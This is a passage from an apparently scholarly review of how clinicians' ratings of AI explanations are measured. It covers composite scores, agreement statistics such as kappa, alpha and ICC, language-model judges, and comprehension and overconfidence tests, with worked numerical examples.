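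With only one expert, a single judgement can also decide the winner. Suppose one algorithm has ranks of 7 for accuracy, 5 for simplicity and 6 for trust, and a rival has 6, 6 and 5. The first wins by 5.89 to 5.63. If the expert had trusted the rival slightly more and swapped the two trust ranks, the rival would have won by 6.00 to 5.53. Estimating how likely such a swap is requires several raters and a measure of their agreement.

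The expert also saw each formula's accuracy, simplicity score and algorithm name before rating it. The rules required the expert to consider accuracy and simplicity, so both counted twice, once directly and once through the trust rating. De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that comparing several formulas is hard even for an expert, who first has to decide what makes a formula interpretable. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, have since updated the benchmark behind the competition and want the field to maintain it as a "living benchmark". A computer can recalculate accuracy and simplicity whenever someone improves an algorithm, but the expert would have to rate the new formulas.

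Weighted sums are more common than harmonic means. In their framework for choosing between models for tabular data, Lotfian Delouee and colleagues define interpretability as

$$I = 5F + 4T + 5C + 5L$$

$F$ is how clearly the model identifies the important features, $T$ is how transparent its structure is, $C$ is how consistent its explanations are for similar patients, and $L$ is the quality of its explanations for individual patients. Each is scored out of 10, so the maximum overall score is 190.

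The four scores come from a checklist of design properties, and all four depend on a single property, whether the model has explainability tools. A model with the tools gets 10 on every score, and a model without them gets 9. The index therefore only distinguishes models that have the tools from models that don't. In the paper's two case studies, one model scores the maximum of 190 and the other seven all score 171. No choice of weights could rank those seven against each other or move any of them ahead of the first.

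The framework's overall score adds five other qualities, such as privacy and scalability, and in this score the weights do change the order of the models. For iron deficiency screening, the MediTab model scores 962 out of 1,020 and the VIME model scores 958. For heart failure, VIME scores 1,004 out of 1,070 and MediTab scores 998. Both cases use the same model scores on the individual criteria and the same weights for interpretability. The main difference is that the heart failure version gives more weight to scalability, where MediTab is weak. SAINT, the only model with full marks for interpretability, ranks last of the eight models for heart failure.

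Changing the weights openly to suit a hospital's needs is legitimate, and Lotfian Delouee and colleagues intend their framework for exactly that. A less visible problem arises when the parts of a score have different ranges. Suppose clinicians rated their understanding of the clock-drawing score at 6 out of 7, and of its more accurate unrestricted rival at 3. A team rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.83 and 0.33, and then gives understanding a weight of 30% and accuracy 70%:

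| How the team enters AUC | Clock-drawing score | Unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands (0.78 and 0.93) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Rescaled so that guessing is 0 (0.56 and 0.86) | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Both rows use the same weights and data, but a different model wins in each. The raw accuracy figures use only the top half of the scale, from 0.5 to 1, so the gap in accuracy counts for half as much as it does after rescaling.

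A team that needs a composite score can report the weight at which the ranking flips. Here the clock-drawing score ranks higher if understanding gets more than 23% of the weight with the raw AUC, or more than 37.5% with the rescaled one. A hospital can then decide whether it would give understanding more weight than that. In most papers it is simpler to keep the measures separate and plot understanding against accuracy, with one point for each model.

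## Measuring agreement between clinicians

Suppose ten clinicians rate an explanation from 1 to 7 and the average is 4. That average describes the explanation if they all rated it near 4. But if five gave it a 1 and five gave it a 7, the average matches nobody's opinion, and ten other clinicians could easily have averaged 3 or 5.

Clinicians can disagree because their ratings are noisy, and someone who gives a 4 today might give a 6 tomorrow. They can also disagree because they read a vague question differently, or because they differ in what they understand or want from an explanation. A team can separate these causes without much extra work. Repeating a few cases late in the survey shows how much each clinician's ratings vary from noise alone. If clinicians are consistent with themselves but differ from one another, cognitive interviews can reveal whether they read the question differently.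 Any remaining disagreement probably reflects differences in what they understand or want, especially if it follows specialty or experience.

Bergomi and colleagues found a weighted kappa below 0.4 for every pair of clinicians, and they suggest that clinicians inherently differ in how they judge explanations. They may be right, but each clinician in Pavia rated each patient only once, so noise in the ratings could also explain the low agreement.

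### Weighted kappa

Weighted kappa suits two raters who rate the same items on an ordered scale. Here, two imaginary clinicians sort 20 explanations into unclear (1), partly clear (2) and clear (3):

| | Clinician B: 1 | Clinician B: 2 | Clinician B: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Clinician A: 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Clinician A: 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 7 | 20 |

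They agree exactly on 14 explanations, or 70%. If they had handed out the same numbers of 1s, 2s and 3s at random, they would have agreed on 34%. Ordinary (Cohen's) kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, (0.70 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34) = 0.55. But it treats a 1 against a 3 as no worse than a 2 against a 3. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

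Here $o_{ij}$ is the observed share of items that A rated $i$ and B rated $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. With the usual quadratic weights, $w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$. The clinicians were one step apart on six of the 20 explanations and never two steps apart, so the observed penalty is 6/20 = 0.30. By chance, they would be one step apart on 48% of the explanations and two steps apart on 18%, so the expected penalty is 0.48 + 4 × 0.18 = 1.20. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.30/1.20 = 0.75.

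With linear weights, which count a two-step disagreement twice as much as a one-step disagreement, kappa would be 0.64. The same ratings can give a kappa of 0.55, 0.64 or 0.75, so a paper has to state its weights. With more than two raters, a team can average weighted kappa over all the pairs, or use Fleiss' kappa if the categories have no order.

### When nearly everyone gives the same answer

Kappa can be very low even when raters almost always agree. Suppose two clinicians say whether each of 100 explanations is understandable. They both say yes to 90, and each says no to five that the other says yes to. They agree 90% of the time, but two people who each say yes 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is −0.05. If they had both said yes to 45 and both said no to 45, they would still agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be 0.80.

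We think this low kappa is informative, though people sometimes call it a paradox and blame the measure. These clinicians never rejected the same explanation, so their answers give no evidence that they can recognise a bad one. They also had very few bad ones to recognise, and a survey with more of them might have given a much higher kappa. Gwet's AC1, which uses a lower estimate of chance agreement when answers are lopsided, is 0.89 for the same 100 explanations. Printing the table of answers is safest, since a team could otherwise report whichever measure is higher.

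Kappa is undefined when both raters put every item in the same category. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) compares a language model's ratings of medical case reports with those of clinicians. Both passed all 30 reports when checking for invented facts, so kappa would be zero divided by zero. The paper reports exact agreement of 1.00, but a rater that passed every report without reading it would have scored the same. On the other questions, the paper counts two scores as agreeing if they are within two points. People answering at random would agree this closely 76% of the time on a five-point scale and 44% of the time on a ten-point scale.

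*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* has a milder version of the problem. The method splits a neural network's internal activity into reusable patterns, and a language model names each one, for example "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria". Four specialists rated 30 of these names from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). The specialists' average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, but the weighted kappas for pairs of specialists ranged from 0.11 to 0.47.

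More than three-quarters of the ratings were 4s and 5s, but this lack of variation doesn't fully explain the weak agreement. Two specialists' ratings of the same name differed by 0.77 points on average. If each had assigned the same set of ratings to names at random, the difference would have been about 0.97, so they agreed only modestly better than chance. The high averages are decent evidence that most of the names are acceptable, but not that any particular name is. Some of the low ratings also had good reasons. For instance, a name such as "Cardiogenic Shock" could specify a cause that the pattern's variables can't distinguish from other kinds of shock.

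### Krippendorff's alpha

In many surveys, each clinician rates only some of the explanations. Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing ratings, any number of raters, and ordered or unordered scales:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \frac{1}{m_u - 1}\sum_{i \neq j}\delta^2(x_{ui}, x_{uj}), \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b}\delta^2(x_a, x_b)$$

$D_o$ is the typical squared gap $\delta^2$ between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the typical squared gap between any two ratings in the survey. Item $u$ has $m_u$ ratings, and $n$ is the total number of ratings, leaving out items that only one person rated. Suppose three clinicians each skip at least one of four explanations:

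| Explanation | Clinician A | Clinician B | Clinician C |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | 4 | – |
| X | – | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 4 | – | 5 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | – |

The squared gaps within explanations are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so $D_o$ is 0.75. The eight ratings form 28 possible pairs, whose squared gaps average 4.82. Alpha is 1 − 0.75/4.82 = 0.84.

This version treats the steps of the scale as equal. For Likert items, the ordinal version is usually better, because it measures the gap between two ratings by how many of the survey's ratings lie between them. Krippendorff recommended relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing no more than tentative conclusions down to 0.667. In the Hegselmann study, alpha was 0.01 on which risk curves to keep, which is about what chance would produce. (Despite the name, this isn't Cronbach's alpha.)

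### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. It suits numerical ratings when every rater has rated every item. The version called ICC(2,1) treats the raters as a random sample of the clinicians who might have taken part:

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

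$\sigma_x^2$ is the variance between explanations, $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance in how generously raters score overall, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the remaining variance. Suppose one clinician rates four explanations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 3, 4, 5 and 6. The variance between explanations is 1.67. The clinicians' averages are two points apart, which gives a variance of 2, and the remaining variance is 0. The ICC is 1.67/3.67 = 0.45.

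The ordinary correlation between these two sets of ratings is a perfect 1, because it ignores the constant gap. *Beyond the Individual* (2026), for example, supports its use of a language model as a rater with correlations of 0.66 to 0.86 between the model's scores and physicians' scores on one dataset. Those correlations show that the scores tend to rise and fall together, but the model could still have scored consistently one point higher than the physicians.

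If the team only wants to rank explanations, the gap between the two clinicians above doesn't matter. The team can leave $\sigma_r^2$ out of the formula, and the clinicians then agree perfectly. The gap does matter if the team plans to accept any explanation rated 4 or more, because one clinician would accept one explanation and the other would accept three.

### One clinician or a whole panel

Averaging the ratings of $k$ clinicians divides the unwanted variance by $k$, so the panel's average is more reliable than any one member's rating:

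$$\text{ICC}(2,k) = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + (\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)/k}$$

Papers often print only this larger number. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, report an ICC(2,k) of 0.49 for five clinicians, and describe their agreement as moderate. To recover the figure for one clinician, let $R$ be the panel's reliability and $r$ the individual's. The ratio of unwanted to wanted variance is $(1-R)/R$ for the panel and $k$ times as large for one person. Setting $(1-r)/r = k(1-R)/R$ and solving gives

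$$r = \frac{R}{k - (k-1)R}$$

The five clinicians' ICC(2,k) of 0.49 implies a reliability of 0.49/(5 − 4 × 0.49) = 0.16 for one clinician, so only about a sixth of the variation in one clinician's ratings reflected differences between the answers. The team would have needed 21 such clinicians to get a panel average with a reliability of 0.80. The study's ten laypeople had a nearly identical ICC(2,k) of 0.50, but only because their panel was twice as large. Their result implies a reliability of 0.09 for one layperson.

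Both figures are legitimate. If a paper compares models by their average ratings, the panel's figure applies to those averages. But on a ward, one doctor usually reads the explanation, and the individual figure is a better guide to whether that doctor will see it as the panel did. A paper should report both figures, or at least give $k$ so that readers can convert one to the other.

### Four specialists and fifty pairs of explanations

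The four specialists in the time-series study also compared explanations of individual predictions. For each of 50 intensive care patients, a language model wrote two explanations of the predicted risk of death, one based on the named patterns and the other on a list of the single measurements that had most influenced the prediction. The specialists chose the better explanation, or called a tie, on three questions: which reasoned better in clinical concepts, which was more actionable, and which was more faithful. "Faithful" meant faithful to the analysis given to the language model, which is narrower than faithfulness to the predictive model's own computation. For the first two questions, the specialists didn't know which explanation came from which method.

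Each cell below gives the number of patients for whom the rater preferred the pattern-based text, preferred the other text, or called a tie. The last row is for GPT-4o, a language model that judged the same pairs.

| Rater | Concepts | Actionability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 38 / 8 / 4 | 24 / 5 / 21 | 3 / 2 / 45 |
| Specialist 2 | 30 / 20 / 0 | 22 / 22 / 6 | 21 / 29 / 0 |
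| Specialist 3 | 30 / 3 / 17 | 23 / 15 / 12 | 14 / 13 / 23 |
| Specialist 4 | 36 / 9 / 5 | 25 / 10 / 15 | 6 / 3 / 41 |
| Specialists' majority | 39 / 4 / 7 | 23 / 9 / 18 | 4 / 4 / 42 |
| GPT-4o | 33 / 15 / 2 | 32 / 18 / 0 | 15 / 11 / 24 |

Fleiss' kappa among the four specialists was 0.04 for concepts, 0.18 for actionability and −0.06 for faithfulness. All four clearly preferred the pattern-based text for its concepts, but kappa can still be near zero if they all simply like explanations built around named patterns. Each would then choose that text for most patients, and the exceptions would be different for each specialist. So the study supports the claim that these specialists liked the format, but it doesn't show for which patients the format gave the better explanation.

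When asked about faithfulness, specialist 1 called 45 of the 50 pairs ties, while specialist 2 called none. This suggests that the question was vague and the specialists probably differed on how big a difference had to be to count. A survey can avoid this by defining a tie or not allowing any.

The researchers attribute the low kappas partly to these habits. They point out that on the concepts question, where kappa was 0.04, two specialists who both chose a side chose the same one in 153 of 226 comparisons (68%). But we would expect about 64% by chance, given how often each specialist chose the pattern-based text, so ties can't be the main reason for the low agreement on that question.

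### Two specialists who agreed

In *Explainable neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence for automated interpretation of corneal topography*, Wang and Qin (2026) built a system to detect early keratoconus, a disease in which the cornea thins and loses its regular shape. Language models turn the system's reasoning into a written report. Two senior corneal specialists rated 20 reports from 1 to 5, averaging 4.8 for logical clarity, 4.7 for traceability of the reasoning and 4.8 for clinical usefulness. In the results section, Wang and Qin give a kappa of 0.92 as evidence that these judgements were stable across reviewers.

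The same two specialists had also set the reference diagnoses for the 20 patients, and the system's diagnoses mostly matched theirs. It is easier to find a report logical when you already agree with its conclusion, so the specialists' agreement with each other could come largely from a shared opinion about the patients. An ophthalmologist who was new to the cases might have found the same reports harder to follow. Wang and Qin hid information from the raters and shuffled the reports, but they acknowledge that some bias may remain and recommend outside reviewers.

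Raters can also agree because they share a blind spot. If both specialists overlook a gap in the reasoning, kappa goes up.

The 0.92 may refer to the diagnoses rather than the ratings, because the paper's discussion section describes excellent agreement on the diagnoses. The averages also suggest this. Whole-number ratings with a mean of 4.8 must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.4, but the paper reports 0.3 for clarity. A standard deviation of 0.3 is possible if the researchers first averaged the two specialists' scores for each report, but only if the specialists disagreed about some of the reports. By our calculation, kappa for clarity could then have been no higher than about 0.6.

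The four specialists in the time-series study had to choose between two fluent accounts of the same patient, which is much harder to agree on. The difference between their agreement of 0.04 and the 0.92 for the eye reports therefore doesn't show that the eye reports were clearer.

### Language models as raters

Clinicians are expensive and slow to recruit, so many teams now use a language model to do the rating. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that did this. Among those that compared the model's ratings with people's, agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks.

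The time-series study presents its clinicians' votes as support for the GPT-4o judge. Most clinicians favoured the same method as GPT-4o on concepts and actionability, but on faithfulness they split 4 to 4 while the judge leaned 15 to 11. A judge that picked a method for each question by tossing a coin would match the clinicians' majority on both concepts and actionability a quarter of the time. For individual patients, the average kappa between GPT-4o and a specialist was −0.03, −0.01 and 0.08 on the three questions. The researchers note that this is similar to the agreement among the specialists, but the similarity is not reassuring because the specialists did not agree with one another.

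The judge was also very sensitive to wording. When the researchers removed the patterns' names and descriptions, its preference on concepts shrank from 33–15 to 24–23. When they had a language model summarise the rival analysis first, the judge preferred that analysis by 39–11. No clinicians repeated these comparisons, so we don't know whether their preferences would have changed too.

Language models do much better on concrete questions. For *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency consultations and recorded whether a chatbot had given in to the patient. Kappa between the physicians was 0.94, and a panel of three language models matched each of them about equally well. But the panel never used the label for avoiding the issue, which the physicians applied to 5% and 11% of the conversations. In *MedRepBench* (2025), a language model scored explanations of medical reports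 on factuality, reasoning and clarity for patients, and had a kappa of 0.82 with the experts' majority vote. The paper describes this comparison as a sanity check, not a substitute for expert assessment.

The results are worse where more depends on judgement:

- In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), language models and specialists made the same blinded comparisons of AI answers. They mostly agreed on the best system but not on the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the specialists'. Combining several judges only brought this to −0.07.
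- *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had two clinicians judge whether 50 AI answers handled uncertainty appropriately. One approved 52% and the other 70%. All four language-model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and adding judges didn't make the verdicts more valid.
- *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) is closer to an understandability survey, because people and language models rated LIME and similarity-based explanations. Their ratings differed significantly, though the models, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model, are now well behind the best.

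Better models may fix some of this, but not the disagreement among clinicians. Even a judge that always predicted the average rating of all clinicians in a specialty would correlate with one clinician's ratings at only about the square root of that clinician's reliability. At a reliability of 0.16, that correlation is 0.40, and it rises only to 0.70 when the judge is compared with the average of a five-person panel. These limits are somewhat higher if clinicians differ mainly in how generously they rate. A team that sees a correlation of 0.40 therefore can't tell a perfect judge from a mediocre one until it knows how well the clinicians agree.

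An understandability rating is also a person's report of their own understanding. A language model can predict what a cardiologist would say about a SHAP chart, but so can a developer, and the computer scientists in the Lahav study predicted doctors' reactions badly. We think language models are most useful before the survey, for finding reports with missing units or contradictory statements so that clinicians don't waste time on them.

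A team that wants to use a judge to extend its survey should first get clinicians' ratings on a good number of cases. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, used 110 cases with physicians' ratings to calibrate their judge and kept another 190 for the evaluation. For each question, the team should then compare the judge's agreement with clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with each other on the same cases. If the clinicians' kappa on a question is near zero, the team should rewrite it before clinicians or the judge answer it again.

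## Testing whether clinicians understand as well as they say

Clinicians can all agree that they understand a model and all be wrong. To check, a team can follow each rating with a comprehension test, made up of questions about the model that have right and wrong answers. The test should cover the same task as the rating, such as naming the finding that contributed most to a sepsis alert.

### Four kinds of question

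The easiest test question has clinicians read a value off the model, such as the risk that a curve gives for 38 breaths per minute. Clinicians need to be able to do this to use the chart, but they may do it correctly without knowing what the number means. For example, Hegselmann and colleagues asked doctors to find the respiratory rate at which a curve had a value of −0.154, on a scale labelled in log10-odds. A doctor could find the right point without knowing that this value lowers the model's predicted risk from its baseline of 7.7% to about 5.5%.

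True-or-false statements can test whether clinicians understand the shape of a curve, such as where the risk is lowest, or what the model does when a value is missing. Guessing gets half of them right on average. Clinicians can also answer some from general medical knowledge, such as that very fast breathing is a bad sign, without understanding the model. The wording can also reveal the answer, because experienced test-takers know that statements containing "all" or "every" are usually false.

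Forward simulation is more demanding, because clinicians have to combine the effects of several features to predict the model's output. But doctors who simply give their own estimate will often match the model, since a good model and a good doctor agree about most very sick patients. People can also do well just by seeing a few outputs. Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, tested 271 members of the public on a system that recommends restaurants to groups of friends. Those who saw practice examples but no explanations still predicted 73% of its recommendations. A forward simulation test therefore needs a comparison group that makes the same predictions without the explanation. It also needs patients for whom the model departs from clinical judgement, such as someone with both asthma and pneumonia. (For a point score, forward simulation is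 only addition. A clinician can add up the points perfectly without noticing that one of them has the wrong sign.)

A team can also plant an error, for instance by turning one curve upside down in a copy of the model, and ask clinicians whether anything is wrong. This test comes closest to what the doctors in the pneumonia project did. A clinician who objects to every curve will find every error, so the survey also needs unaltered curves. Suppose one doctor flags 8 of 10 altered curves and 6 of 10 unaltered ones, while another flags 6 of the altered curves and 1 of the unaltered ones. Subtracting each doctor's false alarm rate from the share of errors they found gives the first doctor 0.2 and the second 0.5, so the second scores higher despite finding fewer errors.

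An upside-down curve mostly tests medical knowledge. To test whether clinicians are reading the explanation, the team can put a contradiction in it, such as a chart where lactate raises the risk next to a sentence where lactate lowers the risk.

### Twelve doctors and eight risk curves

Hegselmann and colleagues collected ratings and test answers from the same doctors about the same risk functions. The twelve doctors worked in anaesthesia and intensive care at a German university hospital. Four had a scientific background, four were specialists and four were residents. They watched a ten-minute video about the model, then wrote their answers on paper, with an interactive version of the functions available on a screen.

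The simplest functions were curves for one feature's average over 48 hours, and the most complex were heat maps that combined one feature's average with another's variability. The team chose two functions at each of four levels of complexity, one that followed medical knowledge and one that contradicted it. Doctors who answered from medical knowledge alone would have done badly on the contradictory ones.

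The doctors got 91% of the reading questions right. Most of their errors were slips, such as giving the value of the neighbouring step on a curve. They also judged 83% of 360 yes-or-no statements correctly. Their accuracy did not differ greatly between functions that followed medical knowledge and functions that contradicted it, which is good evidence that they were reading the charts rather than relying on medical knowledge. Their median certainty was "Certain", the second-highest of seven options.

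The 83% needs a correction for guessing. Suppose a share $c$ of the answers come from knowledge and the rest are random guesses among $k$ options. The share of correct answers is then $p = c + (1-c)/k$, which rearranges to

$$c = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

With $p = 0.83$ and two options, $c$ is 0.66, so the doctors probably knew about two-thirds of the answers. This figure is rough because doctors who misread a chart will do worse than if they had guessed, and those with a vague idea of the answer will do better.

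The paper gives a margin of ±0.02 for the 83%, which is far too small. It equals $\sqrt{0.83 \times 0.17/360}$, the standard error for 360 independent answers, but these answers came from only 12 doctors, who judged 30 statements each. If two answers by the same doctor correlate at only 0.1, the design effect doubles the standard error to 0.04. Correcting for guessing doubles it again, to 0.08, because the correction rescales scores from the range 0.5 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. With 12 doctors, the 95% interval for the corrected score would run from about 0.49 to 0.83.

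We assumed the correlation of 0.1. A team with the raw data can avoid this assumption by giving each doctor a score out of 30 and dividing the standard deviation of the 12 scores by √12, which gives the standard error of the mean score.

The subgroups' median certainty ratings look misprinted. They are "Certain" for doctors with a scientific background, "Certain - Slightly Uncertain" for specialists and "Slightly Uncertain" for residents. On the questionnaire, "Neutral" and "Slightly Certain" come between "Slightly Uncertain" and "Certain", so the specialists' median could span that gap only if exactly half of their 32 ratings were "Slightly Uncertain" or lower and the other half were "Certain" or higher. That is possible, but "Slightly Uncertain" is more likely a slip for "Slightly Certain". The medians are worth checking against the paper's plots of certainty before citing them, because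 this slip would reverse the residents' answer.

Specialists scored best without being the most certain subgroup. They judged 89% of the statements correctly, compared with 82% for doctors with a scientific background and 78% for residents. With four doctors in each subgroup, this is only weak evidence. Comparing each doctor's certainty about a function with their answers about that function would be more informative. The team had 96 such pairs, but the paper reports only averages, so we can't tell whether the doctors knew which functions they had misread. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate their ability to understand these charts.

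Although the same doctors could mostly read the charts, they hardly agreed at all on which functions to keep in the model (the alpha was 0.01). The researchers had expected this because the question was so open to interpretation. Some doctors kept most of the functions and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only functions that matched their medical knowledge. A hospital that wants doctors to vet a model should give them a rule for removing functions, such as removing any that could harm a patient if staff used the model for triage.

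### Confidence and correct answers

A larger study of doctors looked at whether confident readers are more often right. *Interpretability, credibility, and usability of hospital-specific template matching versus regression-based hospital performance* (McGrath, Takamine and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 84 leaders of US veterans' hospitals, such as chiefs of medicine. Each received up to four invented reports and judged whether a hospital's death rate was above average, average or below average. Half the reports used regression, which adjusts statistically for how ill each hospital's patients are. The other half used template matching, which compares a sample of the hospital's patients with similar patients elsewhere.

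The leaders read 81.8% of the template-matching reports correctly, but only 56.5% of the regression reports. With three options, the correction for guessing turns these into 73% and 35%. The gap was mostly about ordinary hospitals:

| True death rate | Template matching | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Above or below average | 96% correct | 89% correct |
| Average, including the high end of average | 67% correct | 27% correct |

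The 27% is lower than the 33% expected from guessing, so many leaders must have seen a difference that the regression report didn't support. The correction for guessing can't account for such errors. If the survey had included only hospitals with unusual death rates, the two kinds of report would have looked almost equally clear. A test for a clinical model should likewise include patients for whom the right answer is that a feature makes no real difference.

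McGrath and colleagues report no association between a correct reading and either confidence or self-rated statistical knowledge, but the evidence on confidence is weak. Confident leaders had about twice the odds of being right, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 5.21, so the survey was too small to rule out either no relationship or a strong one. The interval for statistical knowledge was also wide, from 0.46 to 2.42, though its centre was close to 1. Only about a fifth of the invited leaders took part, and they were reading about hospitals instead of individual patients. Still, a team shouldn't assume that its most confident doctors are the ones who have understood.

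### How much the risk changes

Logistic regression coefficients act on the odds, but clinicians usually think in probabilities. This can make the model harder to interpret than many people expect, given that each feature has a single coefficient. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues give the example of a feature that multiplies the odds by 5 for each extra unit. One more unit raises one person's risk from 10% to 36%, an increase of 26 percentage points, and another's from 25% to 62.5%, an increase of 37.5 points.

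*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* describes a 2024 experiment in which Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues gave 36 AI researchers and practitioners at a bank a forward simulation test. Participants saw the coefficients of models with two features, along with one input and its output. The researchers then changed the input and asked whether the output would rise or fall, and by roughly how much. Some models were logistic, and the others were linear approximations, in which a coefficient adds the same number of percentage points for everyone unless that would take the output below 0% or above 100%.

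Participants did slightly better with the linear models than with the logistic models on the direction of the change, and far better on its size, where the 95% interval for the difference in success was 23 to 50 percentage points. With logistic models, the most common answer about size was "don't know", followed by wrong answers. When the researchers asked which kind of model was easier to use, most participants chose neither. A survey that asked only for their opinions would have badly understated the difference in performance.

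Participants were not told what kind of model they were looking at, so they couldn't have applied the logistic formula even if they knew it. The experiment therefore shows how people interpret coefficients without that information, which a busy doctor might also lack. The participants were AI practitioners rather than clinicians, but there is little reason to expect clinicians to find log-odds easier.

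The same problem affects the additive models that Caruana's and Hegselmann's teams used, because their curves also add up on a log-odds scale. A doctor who rates such a curve as clear may have understood only which way it slopes, so the test should also cover the size of the effect. We wouldn't recommend replacing a clinical model with its linear approximation, which turns any risk below about 7% into zero. The baseline risk in the Hegselmann model was 7.7%, so many patients could get a predicted risk of zero. A small table that converts changes on the curve into changes in risk, for low-risk and high-risk patients, would help without altering the model.

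### Reading too much into an explanation

An explanation can be easy to read and still mislead people about things it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 members of the British public. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease: a bar chart of how important each feature was overall, a map of how the prediction changed with two features, a counterfactual, and the full model. For each explanation, they judged two statements, one that it could settle and one that it couldn't, as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart can't show whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk.

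When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the full model. When it didn't, the correct answer was "cannot infer", and only 39% chose it even with the counterfactual, where participants did best. With the bar chart and the full model, participants who got these latter statements wrong were significantly more confident than those who got them right.

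Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that easily understood explanations are more open to misreading. Participants misread the map and the bar chart more often than the counterfactual. But they misread the full model about as often as the map and the bar chart, even though they found the full model much harder to understand. Exam habits may also have contributed to the misreadings, since people tend to assume that a question has an answer.

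Participants rated the map and the bar chart as easier to understand than the other two explanations, and they also read those two most accurately. The ratings were therefore a fair guide to whether lay people could read an explanation, but a poor one to whether they knew its limits. A clinical survey can test whether clinicians know those limits by including, for each explanation, at least one question that the explanation can't answer. For a SHAP chart, it could ask whether treating the patient's blood pressure would lower their risk of heart disease. The chart shows how blood pressure affected the prediction, so a clinician who answers "yes" from the chart alone has mistaken it for evidence about treatment.

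### Asking for the rating twice

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling that we understand something in much more depth than we do. In the usual demonstration, people rate how well they understand an everyday device, such as a zip, then try to explain step by step how it works. When they rate themselves again, their rating usually falls, because trying to explain the device has made them notice gaps in their understanding.

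In 2021, Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who used additive explanations of single predictions, the family that includes SHAP. According to Xuan and colleagues, these users overestimated how much they had learned and drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of individual cases. For example, a cardiologist who sees a long bar for cholesterol in three patients' explanations might decide that the model relies mostly on cholesterol, though cholesterol could hardly matter for the next hundred patients.

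A survey can take advantage of the illusion by asking for the same rating before and after the test. Waterschoot and Tintarev did this in their restaurant study. After the practice examples, participants rated statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave," answered six questions, and rated the same statements again. Their average rating fell but was still 5.5 on a seven-point scale, while they had answered 72% of the questions correctly.

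Everyone in the study took the test, so we don't know how much the ratings would have fallen without it, perhaps through boredom. To find out, a clinical team could have a few clinicians do an unrelated task instead of the test between the two ratings. The team should also hide the test scores until after the second rating, because clinicians who see their score may just repeat it as their rating. If a paper has space for only one rating, we would choose the second, since by then the clinicians have tried to use what they know.

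The study's six questions also show why each type of question needs its own correction for guessing. Participants who saw no explanations were right 82% of the time when judging whether a recommendation was correct, 73% in forward simulation, and 52% when choosing a change that would alter the recommendation. The first type of question had only two options, while the others had at least four. If we assume exactly four, the corrected scores are 64%, 64% and 36%, so the difference between the first two types came entirely from guessing.

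### An overconfidence score

We can't subtract a test score from a Likert rating, because "Certain" doesn't correspond to any number of right answers. A simple alternative is to ask clinicians how confident they are in each answer, as a percentage. For yes-or-no questions, the scale should run from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. The overconfidence score is then

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{percentage of answers correct}$$

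Here are two imaginary doctors who answer ten statements about a risk curve and happen to give the same confidence each time:

| Confidence | Dr Weber | Dr Rossi |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | right | right |
| 90% | right | right |
| 90% | wrong | right |
| 80% | right | right |
| 80% | wrong | right |
| 70% | right | right |
| 70% | wrong | wrong |
| 60% | right | wrong |
| 60% | wrong | wrong |
| 50% | right | wrong |

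Dr Weber and Dr Rossi both have a mean confidence of 75% and get 60% of the answers right, so both are overconfident by 15 percentage points. But Dr Weber's confidence averages 75% whether the answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't indicate which answers to doubt. Dr Rossi's averages 85% for right answers and 60% for wrong ones, so Dr Rossi is too confident overall but would probably know when to ask for help. A paper should therefore report the difference between mean confidence in right and wrong answers as well as the overconfidence score.

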